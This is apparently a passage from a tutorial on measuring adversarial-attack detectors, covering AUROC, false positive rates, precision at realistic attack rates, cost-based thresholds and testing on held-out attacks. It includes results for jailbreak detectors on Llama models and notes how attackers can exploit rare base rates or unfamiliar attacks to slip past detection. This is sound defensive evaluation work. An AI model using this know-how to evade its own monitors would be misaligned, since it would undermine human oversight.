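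Some users need an even lower false positive rate. In *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) report that experts told them antivirus software needs a false positive rate of at most about one in 10,000. At that rate, the detector in the running example would catch 4% of attacks.

### Curves that cross

A detector whose ROC curve lies above another's everywhere is better at every false positive rate and has the higher AUROC. When the curves cross, the better detector depends on the false positive rate, and the one with the higher AUROC can be worse at a given rate.

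To see how, take a second invented detector with the same clean scores as the running example. Its adversarial scores have a slightly higher mean, 2.5, but are twice as spread out:

| | AUROC | 20% FPR | 5% FPR | 1% FPR | 0.1% FPR | Mean detection rate from 0% to 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.921 | 88% | 64% | 37% | 14% | 26% |
| Wider adversarial scores | 0.868 | 80% | 67% | 53% | 38% | 47% |

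The curves cross at a false positive rate of 6.7%. The second detector gives some attacks very high scores and others scores indistinguishable from those of clean images. The high-scoring attacks stay above even a very high threshold, while the others lower the AUROC.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a more extreme case. Averaged over twelve kinds of attack on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.935. A much simpler detector, which only measures how improbable a stretch of text looks, had 0.574, not far above chance. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 5%, MTK caught 57% of attacks and the simple detector 25%. With thresholds set for 1%, MTK caught 12.5% and the simple one 17.1%. The simple detector recognised attacks that contain gibberish and missed most of those written in fluent English, so its few successes survived the stricter threshold. (The clean test set had 500 prompts, so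 the 1% figures depend on a handful of false alarms.)

### Reporting the low end

The simplest remedy is to report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, which Carlini and Wagner asked for in 2017 so that readers could compare detectors from different papers. They added that a full ROC curve would be even better.

In privacy research, a membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. It is also a detector, and its false positives are examples it wrongly identifies as training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a standard attack that guesses "member" when the model's error on an example is small. The attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set, but it did no better than guessing at every false positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it found no members.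 Another early attack had a lower accuracy, 53.5%, but did better at low false positive rates.

They argue that an average is the wrong measure for security. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time for everyone, but only the first is dangerous. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole curve on logarithmic axes. This has since become normal in the field. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends the same, and *LeakBoost* (2026) treats AUROC as supplementary.

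The argument applies only partly to adversarial examples. A privacy attacker may be satisfied with identifying a few victims with certainty, but an operator who catches 14% of attacks still lets through the other 86%. In both cases, false alarms quickly make the output useless.

A logarithmic axis makes low false positive rates visible. Rates up to 1% take up a hundredth of the width of an ordinary axis, but half the width of a logarithmic axis that starts at 0.01%. A logarithmic axis can't show a rate of zero, and it shouldn't start below the smallest rate the test can measure.

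Another option is the partial area, the area under the curve up to some false positive rate $\alpha$. Dividing it by $\alpha$ gives the mean detection rate over that range, as in the last column of the table above. It doesn't depend on a single point, which *LeakBoost* argues makes it more stable. But Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, note that attempts to use only part of the area have not produced a clear interpretation in terms of decisions. The partial area averages over many thresholds, while an operator runs the detector at one. Škvára and colleagues also try weighting each part of the area by 1/FPR, which amounts to measuring the area with the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis.

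### A good ranking doesn't fix the threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that any change to the scores that keeps their order leaves the whole ROC curve unchanged. A detector can therefore have the same excellent AUROC on two datasets and still need a different threshold on each.

Suppose every score in the running example rises by 0.5 on a new set of images. The AUROC is still 0.921, but the old threshold of 1.645 now flags 12.6% of clean images instead of 5% and catches 80% of attacks instead of 64%.

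Real shifts can be larger. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied it to prompts from real users. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the language model. On Llama-2, this threshold caught 96.5% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 23.6%. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead lowered the false positive rate to 5.4% and the detection rate to 57%. MTK ranks the prompts equally well in both cases, because only the threshold has changed.

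If an evaluator reads the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate off the test set's ROC curve, they are in effect choosing the threshold on the test images. The result shows how well the detector can separate adversarial from clean images at a strict threshold, but not whether a threshold chosen beforehand would flag 1% of clean images.

All these figures also depend on the attacks in the test set. If the running example's adversarial mean were 1 instead of 2, its AUROC would be 0.76.

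### A rate based on a few false alarms

Low false positive rates are also the hardest to measure, since even 10,000 clean images produce only about ten false alarms at a rate of 0.1%. With $n$ clean test images, the measured rate is always a multiple of $1/n$. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) advises adding negatives, here clean images, when such low rates matter.

This uncertainty carries over to the detection rate, because the ROC curve is steep at that end. Suppose an evaluator of the running example lowers the threshold as far as possible without flagging more than 1% of the clean test images. The threshold then depends on where a few of the highest clean scores happen to fall:

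| Clean test images | False alarms allowed | Threshold's true false positive rate (95% range) | Detection rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.3% to 3.6% | 23% to 58% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 29% to 46% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 34% to 40% |

The correct answer is 37%. These ranges would apply even with unlimited adversarial examples, and having only a few widens them further.

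For a threshold fixed in advance, *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the false positive rate, with at most a 5% risk that the true rate is higher, and checks whether this limit is below 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. For example, five false alarms in 1,000 clean inputs give a measured rate of 0.5% but an upper limit of about 1.05%, so the data don't quite support a claim of "below 1%", though they don't show that the true rate is above 1% either.

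Software can also miscalculate the detection rate at low false positive rates. For two malware classifiers, Ben Hmida and Khan report that their graph-based detector has an AUROC of 100% but a detection rate of 0% at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures can't both be right, because an AUROC of 100% means every adversarial input scores above every clean one, so some threshold catches all the attacks with no false alarms. Ben Hmida and Khan attribute the zeros to the shape of the curve when the separation is nearly perfect. The program probably read the value at the curve's bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing.

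### When AUROC is still the right summary

AUROC works well with a small test set because it uses every pair of one clean and one adversarial image. With 200 images of each kind, the running example's AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.03, while its measured detection rate at 1% could be almost anywhere between 25% and 50%. For a researcher choosing between early versions of a detector, AUROC may be the only measure precise enough to show a difference. AUROC also doesn't depend on the ratio of clean to adversarial images, unlike the area under the precision-recall curve, which some researchers prefer when attacks are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that this preference is often poorly justified.

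AUROC also suits an operator who has people review the highest-scoring inputs but doesn't yet know how many they can review, and Flores and colleagues recommend it for this case. Once the number is known, Flores and colleagues recommend measuring precision or recall when that many inputs are reviewed. If the operator decides about each input separately and the threshold is still uncertain, they prefer measures of how accurate the predicted probabilities are, but many detectors don't output probabilities.

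AUROC also helps explain a low detection rate. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK and another detector, HiddenDetect, both missed nearly all the suffix attacks on Llama-3 at a false positive rate of 5%. MTK's AUROC was 0.918, so its scores separated most harmless prompts from the attacks, and it missed the attacks because a few harmless prompts scored even higher. HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.090, so it usually scored harmless prompts higher than attacks.

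## Precision, recall and how rare attacks are

An operator who has just received a flag wants to know how likely it is that the image is adversarial. The ROC curve doesn't show this, because the detection rate describes only adversarial images and the false positive rate only clean ones. The precision does. It is the share of flagged images that are adversarial:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

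On a balanced set with $n$ images of each kind, $TP$ is $n \cdot \text{TPR}$ and $FP$ is $n \cdot \text{FPR}$, so the precision is TPR/(TPR + FPR). Papers that report precision usually call the detection rate "recall". For the running example:

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (everything flagged) | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.84 | 88% | 81% | 0.844 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 84% | 0.841 |
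| 1.645 | 64% | 93% | 0.76 |
| 2.326 | 37% | 97% | 0.54 |

### The precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision (vertical axis) against recall (horizontal axis) as the threshold varies. In the ROC example, the four adversarial images have scores of 3.1, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.9, and the five clean images have scores of 1.9, 0.7, 0.2, −0.4 and −1.1. As the threshold drops past 3.1 and 2.4, recall rises to 50% and precision stays at 100%. Passing the clean image at 1.9 lowers precision to 67%. The next two adversarial images raise precision to 75% and then 80%, at which point recall is 100%. The remaining clean images lower precision to 4/9, the share of adversarial images in the set.

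Every precision-recall curve ends at a precision equal to the share of test images that are adversarial, and a detector that scored images at random would stay near that precision throughout. The baseline therefore depends on the test set, whereas the baseline on a ROC plot is always the diagonal.

Raising the threshold never increases recall. It usually increases precision, but MTK, the jailbreak detector from the previous section, is an exception. It missed most suffix attacks on Llama-2 because their scores were bunched just below its threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would raise its precision on a balanced set from 68% to 93%.

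Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that drawing a straight line between two measured points on a precision-recall plot is a mistake. Suppose an evaluator has measured the running example only at a threshold of 2.326 (372 attacks caught, 10 false alarms) and with everything flagged (1,000 attacks caught, 1,000 false alarms). Halfway between them, 686 attacks are caught with 505 false alarms, which is a precision of 58%, but the straight line would give 74%.

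The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is usually computed as the average precision, which is the mean of the precisions found by setting the threshold at each adversarial image's score in turn. In the small example, this is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8)/4, or 0.89. With ten copies of each clean image, it would fall to 0.63, while the AUROC would stay at 0.9.

### What F1 rewards

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two:

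$$F_1 = \frac{2}{1/\text{precision} + 1/\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so on balanced data a cautious detector can score lower than a useless one. At threshold 2.326, the running example has an F1 of 0.54, while a program that flags every image has an F1 of 0.67.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that F1 is highest when a detector flags the inputs whose probability of being adversarial exceeds half of the best achievable F1. F1 is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the number of attacks plus the number of flags. Flagging one more input, with probability $q$ of being adversarial, adds $2q$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if $2q$ is greater than the current F1.

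The probability cut-off that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5, the cut-off that maximizes accuracy. In the running example the best F1 is 0.844, which puts the cut-off at a probability of 0.422, or a score of 0.84, compared with a score of 1.0 for maximizing accuracy. A detector with no information gives every input the same probability, and Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging every input then gives the highest F1. The monitors that rejected everything in Dang and colleagues' experiments are an example of this.

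Choosing a threshold by F1 also fixes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, even if nobody has decided what that ratio should be. If the best F1 is $F$, a miss counts $(2-F)/F$ times as much as a false alarm. For the running example, this ratio is 1.4 on a balanced set. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, the best F1 is only 0.13 and the ratio is about 14. A worse detector would have a lower best F1 and therefore a higher ratio, although a missed attack would do the same harm.

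### Precision at the real prevalence

The precision in the first table applies only if half of all inputs are attacks. Suppose instead that a share $p$ of $N$ inputs is adversarial. The detector flags $\text{TPR} \cdot pN$ adversarial inputs and $\text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)N$ clean ones, so

$$\text{precision}(p) = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to use with odds, the ratio of adversarial to clean:

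$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by TPR/FPR, which is 12.8 for the running example at threshold 1.645. If attacks are rare, the odds are still low after the multiplication:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms per 100,000 clean inputs | Precision at 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
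|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 15,900 | 84% | 37% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1.645 | 64% | 5,000 | 93% | 59% | 11% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 2.326 | 37% | 1,000 | 97% | 81% | 27% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 3.09 | 14% | 100 | 99% | 94% | 58% | 12% | 1.4% |

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) proposes maximizing recall subject to a limit on the share of flags that are false. If that limit is one half and one input in 1,000 is an attack, the detector in the running example would need a threshold of 4.18, where it catches 1.5% of attacks.

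When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision much more than catching more attacks does. At a threshold of 1.645, with one attack per 1,000 inputs, catching every attack at the same false positive rate would raise precision only from 1.3% to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% at the same recall would raise it to 6.0%.

The same conversion works on published results. For feature squeezing, the rates that Xu and colleagues measured imply:

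| Dataset | Precision on a balanced set | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet | 91% | 1.0% |

On CIFAR-10, that is about 58 false alarms for every attack caught. Even a 5% false positive rate is far too high if attacks are this rare and a person has to check every flag.

If a paper gives only precision, a reader can still work out the precision at a realistic attack rate. A precision of 95% on a balanced test set means the odds that a flagged image is adversarial are 19 to 1. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, the odds are 19 to 999, so the precision is 1.9%. (For an unbalanced test set, first divide the odds by its ratio of adversarial to clean images.) *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends this kind of adjustment where a realistic test set is impractical. At one attack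 per 10,000 inputs, such a set would need about 10,000 clean images for each adversarial one. The paper suggests plotting the adjusted precision against prevalence on a logarithmic axis.

The adjusted precision depends on how accurately the false positive rate was measured. The version of NeuroTrace that raised no false alarms had a precision of 100% in its test, but its actual false positive rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, with one attack per 1,000 inputs, its precision would be about 6% even if it caught every attack.

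### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore how rare something is when they judge what a positive test means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), introduces it with a medical test that gives the correct result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

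Axelsson studied programs that search a computer system's activity logs for break-ins. A small site with a few dozen users might produce 1,000,000 log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the false positive rate is 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of 66%, and one that catches 70% of them has a precision of 58%. If the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and even a detector that catches both intrusions has a precision of about 2%.

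Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. So the site would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. Several of the published detectors Axelsson compared with this requirement had rates ten to a thousand times higher, though a few came close.

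Axelsson's argument depends on the assumed number of intrusions, which he admits is subjective, and on a person investigating each alarm. If an alarm only prompts the user to take another photograph, a precision of 2% may be acceptable.

Because attacks are rare, most flagged images are clean, and a pass looks reassuring even if the detector adds little. At one attack per 1,000 inputs and a threshold of 1.645, 99.96% of the images that pass are clean, compared with 99.9% of all inputs.

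Security researchers have long known about the base-rate fallacy, but it persists. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists it among ten common pitfalls, separately from choosing an unsuitable measure, because even a suitable measure can mislead a reader who forgets how rare attacks are. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) repeats the list as current advice.

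### A threshold from costs

Low precision doesn't by itself make a detector useless, because one missed attack may do more harm than many false alarms. Suppose a miss costs $C_M$, a false alarm costs $C_F$, and correct decisions cost nothing. For an input with score $s$, passing it costs $P(\text{adversarial} \mid s)\, C_M$ on average, and flagging it costs $P(\text{clean} \mid s)\, C_F$. Flagging is cheaper when the first amount is larger. By Bayes' rule, that is when

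$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the heights of the adversarial and clean score curves at $s$. In the running example the left side is $e^{2s-2}$, so the cheapest threshold is

$$t = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_F}{C_M}\right)$$

At one attack per 1,000 inputs, this gives:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Attacks caught | Clean inputs flagged | Precision | Saving compared with no detector |
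|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 17% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 0.5% | 68% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold flags almost nothing and the detector is hardly worth running. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the detector is worth running at the best threshold, even though 97% of its flags are false. With that same weighting, a threshold of 1.0 (the most accurate on a balanced set) would lead to 74% more total harm than having no detector, because the false alarms would do more harm than the caught attacks would have done.

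Anyone who has already chosen a threshold can work backwards to the ratio of harms that would justify it. In the running example, with one attack per 1,000 inputs, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images minimizes expected harm only if a miss is about 275 times as bad as a false alarm. For a threshold that flags 1%, the ratio is about 70. An operator may find it easier to judge whether a ratio is reasonable than to come up with one.

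Changing the mix of training images can have the same effect as moving the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows, with a proof, how to change the proportion of negative examples so that a standard learning method makes the best decisions when some errors are more harmful than others. But Elkan argues that this change has little effect on what some standard methods learn, so it is simpler to keep the training data as it is and adjust the threshold.

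Costs are partly a matter of opinion, so some researchers have looked for a measure that doesn't need them. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, review one such measure for intrusion detectors. It is the fraction by which the detector's decision reduces the uncertainty about whether an input is an attack. In the running example at one attack per 1,000, this is 0.14 at threshold 1.0, 0.16 at 1.645 and 0.13 at 2.326. By this measure, the best of the three thresholds is 1.645, where 99% of the flags are false. As Cárdenas and Baras point out, the measure is also an expected cost, but its costs depend on the prevalence and the detector's error rates and are not chosen by anyone.

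### When nobody knows the prevalence

All these calculations require $p$, which an operator seldom knows. Attacks that the detector misses go uncounted, and past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones.

The prevalence also depends on what counts as one input. Cárdenas and Baras ask designers to state this unit along with the expected likelihood of an attack. Suppose one *client* in 1,000 is an attacker who sends only adversarial images. If one image is flagged at threshold 1.645, there is a 1.3% chance that its sender is an attacker. If a client's first three images are all flagged, each flag multiplies the odds by 12.8, and the chance rises to 68%. This assumes that a client's false alarms are independent, which is doubtful, since an honest client with a blurry camera will probably trigger the detector repeatedly.

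Attackers can partly control the prevalence of attacks. An attacker who needs only one success may send one image a month, and then nearly every flag will be false, however good the detector is. Another may send many images that are meant to be flagged. Axelsson mentions old advice that burglars should approach during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Cárdenas and Baras treat the choice as a game. In their example, a detector catches 75% of attacks and flags half of all clean events, and the attacker chooses $p$ to make the operator wrong as often as possible. The operator minimizes the worst-case error rate by acting on a random four-fifths of the alarms and ignoring the rest. The operator is then wrong 40% of the time for every $p$.

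In the running example, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 1.0. Both error rates are then 15.9%, so the overall error rate is 15.9% at any prevalence. This is the one good argument for setting the two error rates equal. But the threshold is a poor choice if attacks are rare, because at one attack per 1,000 inputs, an operator who flags nothing is wrong only 0.1% of the time. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the worst-case threshold would flag 68% of clean images. The game also unrealistically assumes that the attacker can set any prevalence without effort or expense. In the example above, the attacker's best choice is 40%, which would require 40,000 attacks a day alongside 60,000 clean inputs.

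It is more useful to report figures that don't depend on a guess. The number of false alarms per day depends only on the false positive rate and the volume of clean traffic. If a service receives 100,000 images a day and its staff can check 100 flags, the detector in the running example needs a threshold of about 3.09, at which it catches 14% of attacks. An evaluator can also report the precision at several prevalences, as in the table above. Cárdenas and Baras plot this as one curve for each prevalence from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000,000, with the detection rate on one axis and the share of flags that are false on the other.

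*VAE-Inf* (2026) tests its classifier by flagging exactly as many inputs as there are positives in the data. This makes precision and recall equal, but an operator who doesn't know the number of attacks can't choose how many inputs to flag this way.

### Precision-recall or ROC curves?

Many papers state that AUPRC is better than AUROC when one class is rare. *VAE-Inf*, a recent example, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier.

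They argue that precision-recall curves let readers see a drop in precision that ROC curves don't show. In one simulation, a classifier finds 500 of 1,000 positives and wrongly flags 16% of the negatives. With 1,000 negatives, it raises 160 false alarms and its precision is about 75%. With 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 false alarms and its precision is about 24%. The ROC curve is the same in both cases, but the precision-recall curve is lower in the second. They also re-tested programs that search a genome for microRNA genes, using 13,555 candidates, of which 111 were real genes. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054. Another had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106.

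Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that it is an advantage for the AUROC to stay the same when the class ratio changes. They simulated three classifiers at class ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Each classifier's AUROC stayed constant, but its AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the baseline from the AUPRC, or dividing by it, didn't remove the effect, so AUPRCs from test sets with different class ratios aren't comparable. For anyone who cares mainly about the highest scores, they suggest the partial area under the ROC curve.

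*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* explains what the two areas reward. Both penalize clean inputs that score above adversarial ones. AUROC counts every such mistake equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. Suppose a detector ranks nine images, from most to least suspicious, as

clean, adv, adv, adv, clean, adv, clean, clean, clean.

Its AUROC is 0.75 and its average precision is 0.65. Swapping the first two images raises the AUROC to 0.80 and the average precision to 0.77. Swapping the fifth and sixth instead gives the same AUROC, but raises the average precision only to 0.68.

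So the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, which rarity alone doesn't determine. The paper recommends AUROC when nobody knows how people will use the classifier, or when misses are worse than false positives, and AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses. It also warns that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. The researchers found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and 135 cited only papers that don't make it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) agrees that AUPRC is usually lower than AUROC because it measures something different, and that this doesn't mean AUROC is too high.

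Saito and Rehmsmeier are still right that a precision-recall curve drawn at a realistic prevalence shows an operator how many flags will be false, which few readers can work out from a ROC curve. The critics are right that this is no reason to rank detectors by the area under the curve. Often only a high threshold keeps an attack detector's false alarms manageable, which is a separate reason to emphasize the highest scores. That reason doesn't apply if misses are so harmful that the operator will accept a low threshold.

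An AUPRC from a balanced test set can also rank detectors wrongly. The previous section compared the running example with a second detector, whose adversarial scores are more spread out and which catches more attacks at low false positive rates. The running example has the higher AUPRC on a balanced set (0.92 against 0.90) but the lower one at one attack per 1,000 inputs (0.06 against 0.34). *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of programs that predict missing connections in networks, warns that conclusions from balanced test sets may not hold on imbalanced ones. The partial area up to a false positive rate of 1% puts the second detector ahead without any assumption about prevalence.

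## Testing on attacks not used in tuning

Precision calculated for the right prevalence can still be wrong, because the detection rate in the formula was measured on particular attacks. In the running example, an attack whose images score 1 on average instead of 2 cuts the detection rate at threshold 1.0 from 84% to 50%. The false positive rate does not change, so an operator who watches only false alarms will not notice the drop. Lowering the threshold to 0 would bring the detection rate back to 84%, but half of all clean images would then be flagged.

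### What a detector learns from one attack

Adversarial examples carry traces of how the attack that produced them works. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained networks to identify which algorithm and settings had produced an adversarial example. With a simple method based on JPEG compression, the networks were right 85% of the time. A detector trained on one attack can rely on the same traces, and its training doesn't require it to learn anything more general.

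Suppose a detector measures two properties of an image, each with a standard deviation of 1 on clean images. The attack used in training raises the first property by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so the detector learns to score only the first. A new attack also moves images by a distance of 2, but in a direction 60° from the first attack's. The score then rises by only 2 cos 60° = 1, which gives the 50% above. If the new direction were at right angles to the old one, the score wouldn't change, and the detector would flag attacked images no more often than clean ones.

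The new attack in this example is unfamiliar but no harder to detect, since a detector trained on it would catch 84%. An evaluator can check whether a real detector misses a new attack because it is unfamiliar or because it is harder to detect by training a second copy of the detector on that attack. If the copy also does badly, the detector probably needs to measure something else.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports an example of this in a simple detector that compares an image's activations with the average for clean images and the average for attacked ones. When the attacked average came from M-Attack, a 2025 attack, the detector caught 87 of 100 M-Attack images in one collection of photographs. When it came from SSA-CWA, a 2023 attack, the detector caught 4. It flagged no clean images in either test, so its precision was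 100% both times and did not reflect the drop in detection. On medical images, the same switch made almost no difference (86 caught against 88).

The researchers suspect that attacks disturb fine texture in similar ways but differ in their effect on the image as a whole. Their own detector's results fit this explanation. After tuning on SSA-CWA, a version that reads an early layer of the model caught 91 of the M-Attack images, while a version that reads a late layer caught 35.

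### Holding out whole attacks

To test whether a detector works on new attacks, evaluators should keep some attacks out of every decision about it, including its training, the choice of what it measures, and its threshold. Using a familiar attack on new images or with a different budget isn't enough. Closely related attacks should either all be used in tuning or all be held out. BIM and PGD, for instance, both repeat the FGSM step, so BIM is hardly new for a detector trained on PGD.

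Ben Hmida and Khan train one version of NeuroTrace on a mixture of attacks and test it on each, but decline to call the result "attack-agnostic" because the detector has seen examples of every attack. For a stricter test, they train on attacks that use the classifier's internals and test on attacks that don't, then do the reverse.

When a detector is tested on a new attack, its threshold has to stay fixed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, show why AUROC can't replace this test. Their detector computes 51 statistics of an image, such as the share of fine detail, and passes them to a small classifier. Their best version was 99.7% accurate when trained and tested on Carlini-Wagner examples. The same detector was only 89.8% accurate on DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial images, though its AUROC was still 0.993. If the scores for clean and adversarial images followed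 normal curves of equal width, that AUROC would allow an accuracy of about 96% at the best threshold. Much of the loss therefore probably came from the threshold, which an operator couldn't have corrected without examples of the new attack.

If the threshold and the clean images stay the same, the false positive rate must be identical for every attack, and readers can sometimes check this. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trains a detector on a fast gradient attack and PGD, then tests it on four other attacks. The detector catches 98% to 100% of each. The published accuracy, recall and precision are consistent with 100 clean and 100 adversarial images per attack, with 5, 11, 8 and 10 false alarms. Since these counts differ, either the clean images or the threshold must have changed between tests. Different random samples of clean images could easily explain a spread this small.

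As with the pooled confusion matrix, an average over attacks can hide a weakness. Another detector in the same comparison caught an average of about 77% of adversarial examples across four attacks, but its rate was 51% for Carlini-Wagner and 80% to 90% for the other three.

### The stronger attack of 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods in 2017, first with an attacker who didn't know that any detector was present. Even then, six of the ten did significantly worse than researchers had believed. Several had looked excellent against weaker attacks:

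| Detector | Weaker attacks | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues (network on hidden activations) | 99% caught | CIFAR-10: 81% caught, 28% of clean images flagged |
| Filter statistics, first stage | ImageNet: 80% caught, none flagged | MNIST: 62% caught, 37% flagged; CIFAR-10: 56% caught, 40% flagged |
| Grosse and colleagues; Gong and colleagues (trained networks) | Nearly 100% caught | MNIST: about 98% caught; CIFAR-10: 70% caught, 40% flagged |
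| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST: 96% caught, under 1% flagged | MNIST: 75% caught; CIFAR-10: 95% caught |

The weaker attacks were FGSM and JSMA, except for the filter-statistics detector, whose inventors had used an early optimization attack. That detector has several stages and flags an image if any stage flags it. Because its first stage was so poor, the full detector flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

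Most of these results don't test a detector on an unfamiliar attack, because Carlini and Wagner retrained the filter-statistics detector and the Grosse and Gong detectors on examples from their own attack, and trained Metzen's the same way as Gong's. The detectors failed on CIFAR-10 even after this training, so the attack was hard to detect as well as new. (Grosse and Gong had never claimed that their methods worked on CIFAR-10.) The filter-statistics comparison changes both the attack and the dataset.

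The dropout detector gives a cleaner comparison. It runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the predictions vary too much, so it needs no adversarial examples for training. On MNIST, changing only the attack lowered its detection rate from 96% to 75%. Yet it detected 95% of the images made with the new attack on CIFAR-10, where the trained detectors did worst.

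Carlini and Wagner advise testing with strong iterative attacks, but the evaluator must still choose among many of them. A detector may catch the examples produced by one attack and miss those produced by another.

### MEAD: several attacks on every image

Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, proposed running a collection of attacks on each image and counting only the worst result. The evaluator discards every altered image that doesn't fool the classifier. An image then counts as one true positive if the detector flags all its remaining versions, and as one false negative if it misses any of them. Clean images count in the usual way.

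This amounts to giving each source image $x$ the lowest score among its successful attacks:

$$s_{\text{worst}}(x) = \min_{a \in S(x)} s(a(x))$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of attacks that fooled the classifier on $x$, and $s(a(x))$ is the detector score of the version made by attack $a$. The evaluator can then draw a ROC curve from these scores and the clean ones. An image that no attack could alter successfully drops out.

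Suppose three attacks succeed on every image and the detector catches each of them 90% of the time. If the misses all fall on different images, 30% of the images have a miss and the worst-case detection rate is 70%. If the detector misses all three attacks on the same images, the rate is 90%. If the misses are independent, it is

$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

The worst-case rate adds information because the separate rates can't show which of these is true. It is the relevant rate for an attacker who can try one method after another until something passes. It is too harsh on the detector if the operator blocks a client after the first flag, because the attacker may be blocked before trying the method that works.

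Granese and colleagues vary both the attack program and its objective, the quantity that an attack such as PGD is designed to increase. Of their four objectives, the usual one is cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the correct label falls. Two others measure how far the prediction vector has moved from the one for the original input. The fourth, Gini impurity, is largest when the classifier gives every class the same probability.

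A toy experiment shows why this matters. The researchers drew 300 points around each of two centres, trained a small network to separate the two groups, and attacked it with PGD under two objectives. Cross-entropy pushed points deep into the other group's region, while Gini impurity pushed them towards the boundary. They then trained a detector on each kind of attack:

| Detector trained on | Accuracy against cross-entropy | Accuracy against Gini impurity |
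|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71% | 62% |
| Gini impurity | 63% | 87% |
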